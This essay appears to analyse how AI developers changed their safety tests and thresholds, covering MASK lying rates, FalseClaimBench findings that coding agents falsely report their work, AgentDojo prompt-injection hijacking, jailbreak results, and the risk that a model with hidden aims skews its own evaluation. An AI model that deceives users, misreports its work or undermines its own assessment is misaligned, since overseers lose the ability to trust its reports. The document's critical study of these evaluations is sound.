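xAI explains the new scoring in a footnote. MASK-Rectified does not count an answer as a lie if the model is "obviously (model-aware) role-playing" and not asserting a genuine belief.

This corrects a real weakness in MASK. In its earlier model cards, xAI defined lying as knowingly making a false statement that is intended to be received as true. Suppose a user asks the model to play a quack doctor in a comedy sketch, and the model, in character, says that copper cures arthritis. The line contradicts what the model believes, but nobody is supposed to take it as true, so it isn't a lie under xAI's definition. If MASK contains many items like this, the old scores overstated how often the model lied, and a better benchmark would leave these items out.

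The bracelet shop is harder to classify. The model is playing a part there too, because the hidden instruction told it to act as a salesman, and it might even note in its written reasoning that it is "acting as the shop's assistant". But the customer can't see the instruction or the reasoning, so she may buy the bracelet because she was told it cures arthritis. The term "model-aware" suggests that the rule depends on whether the model knows it is role-playing. If so, the answer could be excused under MASK-Rectified, though it would still count as a lie under a rule based on whether the user knows.

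We can't tell from a one-sentence footnote which way xAI's graders would decide. A few examples of excused answers would mostly settle this. It would also help to know who or what grades the answers, and how often two graders agree about what is obvious. The number of reclassified answers matters most, because the correction would be minor if it excused 3% of lies but would make this a different test if it excused 90%.

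### Why the fall cannot be divided

Between Grok 4.1 with reasoning and Grok 4.5, the published rate fell from 49% to 0.67%, or by 48.3 percentage points. Some of that may come from a more honest model and some from a more lenient rule. To separate them, we would need to know what Grok 4.5 scores under the old rule. Call that number x. Then

48.3 = (49 − x) + (x − 0.67)

where the first bracket is the change in the model and the second is the effect of the new scoring. xAI has not published x, and very different values are possible.

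| Grok 4.5 under the old rule (x) | Change due to the model | Change due to the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 48.3 points better | None |
| 25% | 24 points better | 24.3 points |
| 49% | None | 48.3 points |
| 60% | 11 points worse | 59.3 points |

In the last row, the score improves even though the model has become less honest. For the scoring change to explain the whole improvement, about 483 of the 490 lies that Grok 4.1 told per 1,000 questions would have to be exempt under the new rule. That seems like a lot, so some of the improvement is probably real. But MASK uses system prompts to pressure the model to lie, and if most of those prompts assign the model a role, a broad reading of "role-playing" could exempt a very large share of the lies.

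Even x would not isolate the effect of training. An instruction alone lowered Grok 4 Fast's rate by 26 points, and xAI does not say what instructions Grok 4.5 had during the test. The questions may have changed too, since xAI describes the dataset as "derived from MASK". A score of 0.67% would be 6.7 answers out of 1,000, so xAI either used a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

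Getting x should take little work. If only the grading changed, xAI could regrade its stored Grok 4.5 answers under the old rule, or its stored Grok 4.1 answers under the new one. The regraded model would then have scores on both versions and could serve as an anchor. OpenAI did this with its Production Benchmarks.

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are easier to compare because xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives MASK-Rectified scores for both. The rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and nearly three times as high, 1.90%, for Grok 4.6. If there were about 1,000 questions, that would be roughly 7 lies against 19, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With 300 questions, it would be about 2 against 6, which could easily be chance. xAI corrected the MASK results five days after publishing the card, without listing the earlier figure. Both rates are low and the increase is not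 alarming in itself, but this is the only comparison since Grok 4.1 in which the scoring rule appears to have stayed the same.

### Whether MASK was the right test

There is a good case that MASK was a poor proxy for loss of control from the start. If so, losing it as a release condition matters less. The model in the bracelet shop lies because its operator told it to. This is bad for the customer, but the operator still controls the model. A model that was escaping control might tell the truth about bracelets but lie about whether it had copied itself to another server. MASK could pass this more dangerous model and fail the one that was following instructions.

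xAI recognized part of the problem. In both 2025 frameworks, it noted that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. And even if MASK were a good proxy, it is difficult to see why one in two would be the right limit. xAI gave no argument connecting that rate to any level of risk.

Still, deception makes most other checks on a model less reliable, because people often have to depend on what it tells them about its own work. xAI's FalseClaimBench is more relevant to this problem than questions about arthritis and bracelets, because it compares what a coding agent reports having done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. About 16% of Grok 4.5's reports therefore contained something false, yet the same model card gives its dishonesty rate as 0.67%.

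The two figures are compatible, because a false report can be an honest mistake and FalseClaimBench does not measure what the model believed. But for someone deciding whether to trust a coding agent's account of its work, 16% is probably the more useful number. xAI listed that result under coding abilities, not honesty, and did not report FalseClaimBench for Grok 4.6.

### Two agent tests that xAI stopped reporting

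xAI also stopped reporting two public benchmarks in its model cards in July 2026. AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to tools will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment. AgentDojo measures how often prompt injection can hijack a model, for example to make it send out private data. Lower scores are better on both.

| Model | AgentHarm: malicious requests answered | AgentDojo: successful attacks |
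|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 17% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with / without reasoning | 8% / 10% | 0% / 3% |
| Grok 4.1, with / without reasoning | 14% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4.1 on both tests, but xAI's description of the results barely changed, so readers had to check the tables to see the decline. xAI wrote in both model cards that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm. This was true both times, but Grok 4.1 with reasoning answered 14% of the requests and Grok 4.20 answered 30%. xAI also said in both cards that its safety training was able to "greatly improve" robustness to attack, while the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 5% to 33%.

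The newer cards do cover some of the same risks. HackerBench, an internal xAI test, includes harmful and borderline requests about hacking, and Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of them, against 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But outsiders cannot run HackerBench, and it covers only cybersecurity, while AgentHarm also covers fraud and harassment. xAI also reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attacks placed in the user's message or the system prompt. Neither card gives a result for attacks hidden in tool output, which seems a significant omission for models that xAI sells mainly as agents. Without that result, readers cannot tell whether Grok 4.5 fixed the weakness that AgentDojo exposed in Grok 4.20.

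### The virology threshold

In its February 2025 draft, xAI also suggested a limit of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in a virology laboratory. xAI noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and that the best language model at the time scored 35.4%. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5%, and xAI called the model's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and chemistry "solid but sub-threshold".

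The 15% limit in xAI's draft was only an example, and xAI never adopted it. In the August 2025 framework, xAI kept VCT as a benchmark but set no limit for it, so the 65.5% score does not show that xAI raised a limit. The two numbers also may not measure the same thing. In the draft, xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if scores stayed within the thresholds, which suggests that it meant to test models with their safeguards on. Refusals alone could then keep a score below 15%. But xAI did not explicitly say it would test models this way, and it described the same benchmarks as measures of capability.

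Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on VCT without safeguards, according to the current version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), revised on July 20. The original July 14 version did not say whether safeguards were on for VCT, but it said they were on for WMDP, a related set of multiple-choice questions. The revised card says they were off for WMDP and gives the same scores, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. xAI probably corrected a mistaken description, but the difference matters because a high score with safeguards on would mean that ordinary users could get those answers too.

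The larger problem is that xAI has published no threshold to support the term "sub-threshold". In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that the model, which scored 67.4% on VCT, is below the safety thresholds that its June framework "defines", but the framework contains no numerical threshold for VCT or any other test. xAI may have one internally, but readers can see only that its models now score about three times the expert average and that xAI considers this acceptable. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage somewhat, because the human averages likely understate what a specialist with experience of the particular problem could do, as xAI noted in the Grok 4.1 card.

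### The refusal tests that covered only English

xAI handled one change to its tests much better. Its main refusal test contains several thousand harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that an error in the settings had limited its earlier published results to the English requests. Grok 4 Fast's perfect score, with 0% of harmful requests answered, therefore showed nothing about the other five languages.

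Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning and 5% without. If each language had the same number of requests and the reasoning model refused every English one, it must have answered about 8% of those in other languages. These scores don't show whether Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4 Fast, which might have done just as badly in Arabic or Japanese. xAI could have made the two comparable by also publishing Grok 4.1's English-only score or by rerunning the older models.

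But xAI disclosed and explained the error, and warned that the new results were "not directly comparable" with the old ones. Five months later, it put Grok 4.20's score on the modified MASK next to Grok 4's 43% without any such warning.

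## What happened when models reached the top of the tests for dangerous capabilities?

xAI's newest models scored well enough to meet the limits that xAI had dropped. Anthropic had the opposite problem in February 2026, when its model Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on tests where a low score was the reassuring result. A developer in that position can build a harder test, ask experts or its own staff what the model can do, or protect against the capability as if the model had it.

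Anthropic did some of each. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 goes through the tests one by one and explains what the company relied on once most of them had stopped working.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards and had to decide whether the model had crossed either of two higher thresholds. A model crosses CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. It crosses AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

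Neither threshold is a score, so Anthropic set a mark for most individual tests. Most of these are rule-out tests, but Anthropic also has a few "rule-in" tests, with higher marks, which are meant to identify a model that has crossed a threshold. Even when a model reaches a rule-in mark, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, weigh all the evidence and make the decision.

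The table shows how Opus 4.6 did on the AI-research tests. Most of the results are the best of many attempts.

| Task | Mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental software around the model |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Writing software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
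| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Forecasting a time series, hard variant | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 (missed) |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% (missed) |
| Second suite: scaled-down research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.612 |

Anthropic concluded that the first suite, which is every row but the last, was saturated or close to it, and said it would stop using the suite. It also described its automated ASL-4 biology tests as "largely saturated" and no longer useful for ruling anything out. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six computational tasks about analyzing and engineering pathogens, and it beat the human expert baseline on BioMysteryBench, a more general test.

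In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the public puzzles in Cybench with 30 tries at each, and 66% of another benchmark, CyberGym, with one try. Anthropic said the model had saturated all its current cyber tests, although the CyberGym score was well below the maximum. It also said it had seen abilities in internal testing that the benchmarks did not capture. Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for cybersecurity, so the results could not trigger any action under it. The company still added faster detection of misuse and said it might start blocking traffic that it judged malicious.

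### Harder tests

The most direct replacement is a harder test, because a low score on it supports the same argument as before, though perhaps not for long. Anthropic had already extended its biology tests once, adding harder ones for ASL-4 to those for ASL-3. It reports that Opus 4.6 met or exceeded the thresholds on all the ASL-3 biology tests except one, which requires DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. It reports that the model also passed most of the automated ASL-4 tests. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the second AI-research suite, above the threshold of 0.6.

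The result also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the low-level code 300 times faster. If Anthropic had raised the pass mark from a 100-fold to a 300-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 would have failed with the standard software (190 times faster) and passed with the experimental software (427 times). A harder test run only with the standard software would therefore have ruled out a capability that the model showed with better tools. Anthropic acknowledges that current tooling, rather than the model itself, may limit performance.

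Faulty test problems can also keep a model's score below a threshold. Anthropic has an earlier checkpoint for whether a model can do software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. It tests this with 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified and sets the mark at 50%. Opus 4.6 fell just short, solving 21.24 of the 45 on average, or 47.2%. That same month, OpenAI's auditors found many unfair tests in problems of this kind. If three of the 45 were impossible to pass fairly, and Opus 4.6 always failed them, removing them would raise its score to 50.6%. Anthropic calls its 45 problems "valid", so it may have screened out the bad ones. Reaching the mark would have changed little, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to that checkpoint.

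Anthropic considered building tests of longer and more complex work, but it expected to depend more on expert judgment, as it already did in biology. This is understandable, since it is much harder to write an automatic test for whether somebody can manage an ambiguous project for a week than to check whether code runs 100 times faster.

For other tests, nobody knows what score would be worrying. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on "creative biology" questions, and biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of them. The questions concern unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, and Anthropic treats the results only as a weak signal. It would expect a model that scored badly to be little help with new weapons, but it couldn't say how high a score would mean that a model could help significantly. It also worried that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small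 improvements.

### Trials with biologists

Because models had reached the top of the automated tests, Anthropic relied on experiments with people to argue that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans for new biological procedures. Some could use the model, and the others had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the group with the model scored about twice as high.

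Anthropic had decided in advance that it would treat the result as alarming only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to work. Fixing the criteria beforehand makes Anthropic's explanation more convincing than one invented afterwards, but the trial was very small. If ten people had the model, and one in five experts like them could fully succeed with it, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of the ten did.

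In the other trial, experts wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the scoring, which counts critical failures, up to 18. Anthropic gives results for three models.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

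People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the three results rank in the same order as the number of days participants had, and Anthropic says the different conditions may explain some of the differences. So we can't tell from the trial whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. The automated tests don't resolve this either, because Opus 4.6 did better on the creative biology questions (60.3% against 52.4%) but slightly worse on two long virology tasks.

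Anthropic also lowered its threshold for an important sign of increasing capability, from an average below 4.5 failures (25% of 18) in earlier rounds to one below 1.8 (10%) for Opus 4.6. It did so after consulting experts, saying the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex procedure in the physical world. Fewer failures mean a more helpful model, so the new threshold is harder to reach. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, well above both thresholds, so the change doesn't affect the conclusion about that model. But a later model that averaged 3 failures would no longer count as an important sign of increasing capability, as it would have under the old threshold.

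If each of the 18 failures happened independently and with equal probability, about one set of instructions in 180 would be free of critical failures at the old mark, an average of 4.5, compared with about one in 7 at the new mark of 1.8. Real failures probably cluster, with some people making many and others few, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, the old mark looks more like an early warning, while the new one looks more like the point at which the model is already giving real help. There are good arguments for either, but a developer that chooses the new mark has less time to prepare.

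Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model on the whole process of developing a biological weapon. They found it useful for summarizing literature and producing many ideas quickly, but said it invented citations, agreed too readily with its users and could not reliably tell good ideas from bad ones. A US government testing center also examined the model for a week, but Anthropic does not report the findings in the card.

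Experts can notice things that no automatic scoring would catch, such as a plan that looks impressive but would fail at an obvious step. But they have to guess how far a model's help would get a real attacker. Anthropic, which admits to the same difficulty, says the CBRN-4 conclusion is less clear than it would like. It says it has a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and what they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

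### A survey of 16 employees

For AI research, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its own staff's opinions. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and surrounding software. Anthropic reports that 11 thought this was unlikely, 3 thought it was likely and 2 thought the model could already do the job.

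Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the result as 0 of 16.

The employees also said the model missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. In records of how its staff used the model, Anthropic separately found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures seem like better evidence than the headline count, because a single clear example of a job the model can't do counts against full automation.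 But the staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. Anthropic called the case that the model fell below the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the employees who used the models most. This time it also included people who used them less, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic recognized the drawback that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

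### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a longer document about the dangers of all its models, and asked METR to review the part on automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this.

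The most important objection is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though most people would find a 40% chance frightening. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

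Following up only with employees who gave worrying answers is a subtler problem. If two employees answered "unlikely" because they misunderstood the question, and two others answered "likely" for the same reason, talking only to the second pair corrects their mistakes and leaves the others in place. The count of worrying answers can therefore only go down. Employees may also find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and rated this a minor issue.

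METR was more critical of the 0 out of 16 figure. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said the chance was below 50%, but "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after follow-up, and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the Risk Report and prepared an updated review on that assumption.

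The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", described employees' answers as a main input to the ASL-4 decision, and introduced the crucial table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubts that people can judge such things accurately in any case, because its randomized trials with software developers showed how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work.

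METR also thought that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while humans only chose the overall direction, AI progress could speed up enormously without anyone being fully replaced. A survey about full replacement would miss this even if everyone answered correctly.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. The record of public use is good evidence, but it exists only because Anthropic had released the model, so nobody could have used it in February to decide on the release.

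The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in his post *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. He wrote "Yikes" about Anthropic relying on an employee survey to go ahead, but added that every other developer's system was worse.

Staff judgment and the automated tests can also both fail when the model being tested helps with the testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results, often under time pressure. A model with hidden aims could in principle have influenced its own assessment. Anthropic found no evidence of such aims and did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it warned that its teams might come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

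### Comparison with a model already assessed

By mid-2026 Anthropic was also replacing the old tests with the argument that a new model was no more capable than one it had already examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model's capabilities do not go beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend).

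This argument needs much less testing, and it's often reasonable. If a company has good reason to think one model is safe to release, a weaker model with the same safeguards and no new harmful behavior should be safe too. But the second conclusion can't be stronger than the first. If the first model's assessment relied on a doubtful survey, the same doubts apply to every model Anthropic compares with it, even if the later model's card doesn't mention a survey.

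A model can also be weaker overall but stronger in the one respect that matters. Anthropic saw something like this while training Opus 4.6. Some versions it tested did better in the weapons tests, while others did better in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the best score any version achieved. A comparison between two finished models also needs separate results for biology, cybersecurity and research, because an average could hide a large gain in one of them.

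### Assuming that the capability is present

A developer can also stop trying to show that a model lacks a capability and apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in that category as a precaution. In September, it designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level in its framework, which requires safeguards even during development.

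The precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Suppose Alder can no longer test whether its newest model is dangerous, but its engineers think there is a 30% chance that the model could guide an amateur through a real break-in. If Alder's rule requires extra safeguards only for models shown to be dangerous, it can release this one without them. Under a precautionary rule, it has to add them because it can't show that the model is harmless.

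The rule also gives developers a reason to build better tests. A weak test rarely proves anything, which is convenient for a developer that has to act only once danger is proven, but a burden for one that has to prove the absence of danger.

After a precautionary designation, the safety claim depends on the safeguards, so OpenAI needs evidence that they work against people trying hard to defeat them. Capability tests no longer help much with that, and if the safeguards fail, OpenAI has no other argument that the model is safe.

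The precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" settled which safeguards it needed at that level, but did not show that it was below "Critical". Seven months later, OpenAI classified a model as "Critical". When every new model gets the same label, people can't use the label to tell which models are more dangerous, which is also the problem with a saturated benchmark. A developer that already assumes a model is dangerous may also see little point in measuring further, so it's important to keep testing models after the safeguards are in place.

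As a precaution, Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, according to the model's card. It did something similar but less obvious with Opus 4.6 and AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks of a model pursuing aims of its own. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely on difficult and subjective judgments about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the launch.

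This makes the survey less important than it first appears. Even if all 16 employees had said that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic's policy would have required roughly the same two things, although Anthropic should then have had the written case ready before the release. The trials with biologists mattered more, because Anthropic did not apply ASL-4 safeguards to Opus 4.6. If those trials were misleading, Anthropic released the model with weaker protections than its policy called for.

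### From one researcher to the pace of AI progress

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic rewrote its policy, including the threshold the survey was about. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and includes a changelog going back to 2023. The following history comes from that changelog and from Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), which explains some of the changes at more length.

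| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and not merely the productivity of researchers |
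| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused and that seems likely to accelerate further |

"Effective scaling" combines the growth in computing power with the growth in how efficiently developers use it. In Anthropic's example in the July version, developers triple both their computing power and their efficiency each year, for an effective increase of 9 times a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually speed up progress much less, because they would still have to wait for computers and experiments. The April clarification therefore matters, because anyone who had read version 3.0 as being about productivity would have expected a model to cross the line far sooner.

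In the July version, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI to cross the threshold. Anthropic also settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have fallen to half its old rate because better chips had become harder to make, but AI tools doubled it again. Measured progress would be the same as before, and half of it would be due to AI. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and here the old trend might just continue.

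The new threshold is much higher than the one the 16 employees considered. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does would have crossed AI R&D-4, but it would not necessarily cross the new threshold, which requires replacing the entire research staff, including senior people, or doubling the pace of the field. The survey result therefore can't be compared with later statements that a model is below Anthropic's AI-research threshold.

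Anthropic's rewritten policy replaces the lower bar with a separate threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic promises to report regularly on the risk of sabotage. The threshold and reports cover much of what the written case under AI R&D-4 was for, but they don't cover the possibility that people would deliberately misuse a model that can do a junior researcher's job.

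The new test also differs in that it measures a trend rather than a single model. Anthropic can give a model a coding task before releasing it, but it can only observe that progress has doubled after the models responsible have been in use for months. The definition allows for this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects, but an expectation is a judgment, so the test again relies on staff opinion. Anthropic also needs a way to add up progress across many abilities. This is usually done by combining benchmarks into an index, as in the ECI, but if those benchmarks are saturated, the index will show progress slowing when it isn't.

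In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic found no dramatic acceleration that it could attribute to AI and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. By September 2026, in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, it described the test as a "sustained 2x acceleration".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has also changed the measure in its threshold for AI research by removing the phrase "2x from 2020–2024 rates" from its safety framework. The phrase left open how to measure progress, among other things, but critics could at least argue from a specific multiple and period. Anthropic has kept the multiple but replaced the fixed period with a baseline that is partly an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

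### The two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has also reworded its weapons thresholds. Its newer system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". CB-1 covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 is close to the older ASL-3 threshold.

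CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent graduates of leading doctoral programs. Without modern AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the lack of such experts is now the main obstacle. A model reaches CB-2 if it could fill that specialist's role all the way from designing the weapon to spreading it.

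The corresponding threshold for Opus 4.6, CBRN-4, was about substantially helping a moderately resourced state program. It isn't obvious which threshold a model would cross first. A state program may already employ the specialists, so a model that merely speeds up their work might help it a good deal, crossing CBRN-4 without reaching CB-2. But a model that adds little to what a state can already do might give a small team everything it lacked. A 2026 model described as below CB-2 would therefore not necessarily have been below CBRN-4.

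The newer definition is easier to test, because someone could in principle give one team the model and another team a specialist, then see whether the first team does as well on a harmless equivalent. It is much harder to design an experiment that tests whether a model "substantially" helps a state. The July policy has no separate threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, which the older category included.

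### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Until it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold, or if the model had crossed that threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have had to wait.

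Version 3.0 ended that unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. For CB-2, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain no significant help. That would probably require security that could resist some very capable thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detecting the threat.

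Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both only for models that cross the AI-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

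Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company might make things worse. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and the total risk does depend on what every developer does. But the old promise also gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to finish its safeguards on time, and it gave outsiders a simple way to tell whether the company had kept its word, which this argument leaves out.

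The new conditions are hard for outsiders to check because they depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and noted that this had always been true.

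## Do safety tests measure safety or something easier?

A developer can keep its tests and thresholds unchanged and still make a poor safety claim, because the tests may never have measured safety. Such tests would lack construct validity. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's honesty, and a test is based on a guess about how that property would show in the model's behavior.

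Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety tests as biologists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Her example is a paper claiming that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The measurement could be perfect and the claim still wrong, since the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Alder has the same problem when it counts passwords found in practice networks and then makes a claim about cyber misuse.

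AI tests often have weak construct validity, meaning they may not measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found problems in how the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical methods to compare models. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show that safety tests are worse than others.

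### How much of a safety score is general ability

The best-known criticism of safety benchmarks is that many of them mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with data in *Safetywashing*. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differ most, and used each model's value on that combination as its capability score. This score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat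 models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned every scale so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. This kind of correlation compares rankings. For n models it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

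Suppose Alder ranks five models by capability and then by a safety test, and the two rankings differ only in that the top two models swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If the safety test had exactly reversed the capability ranking, the correlation would be −100%.

The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
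|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
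| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
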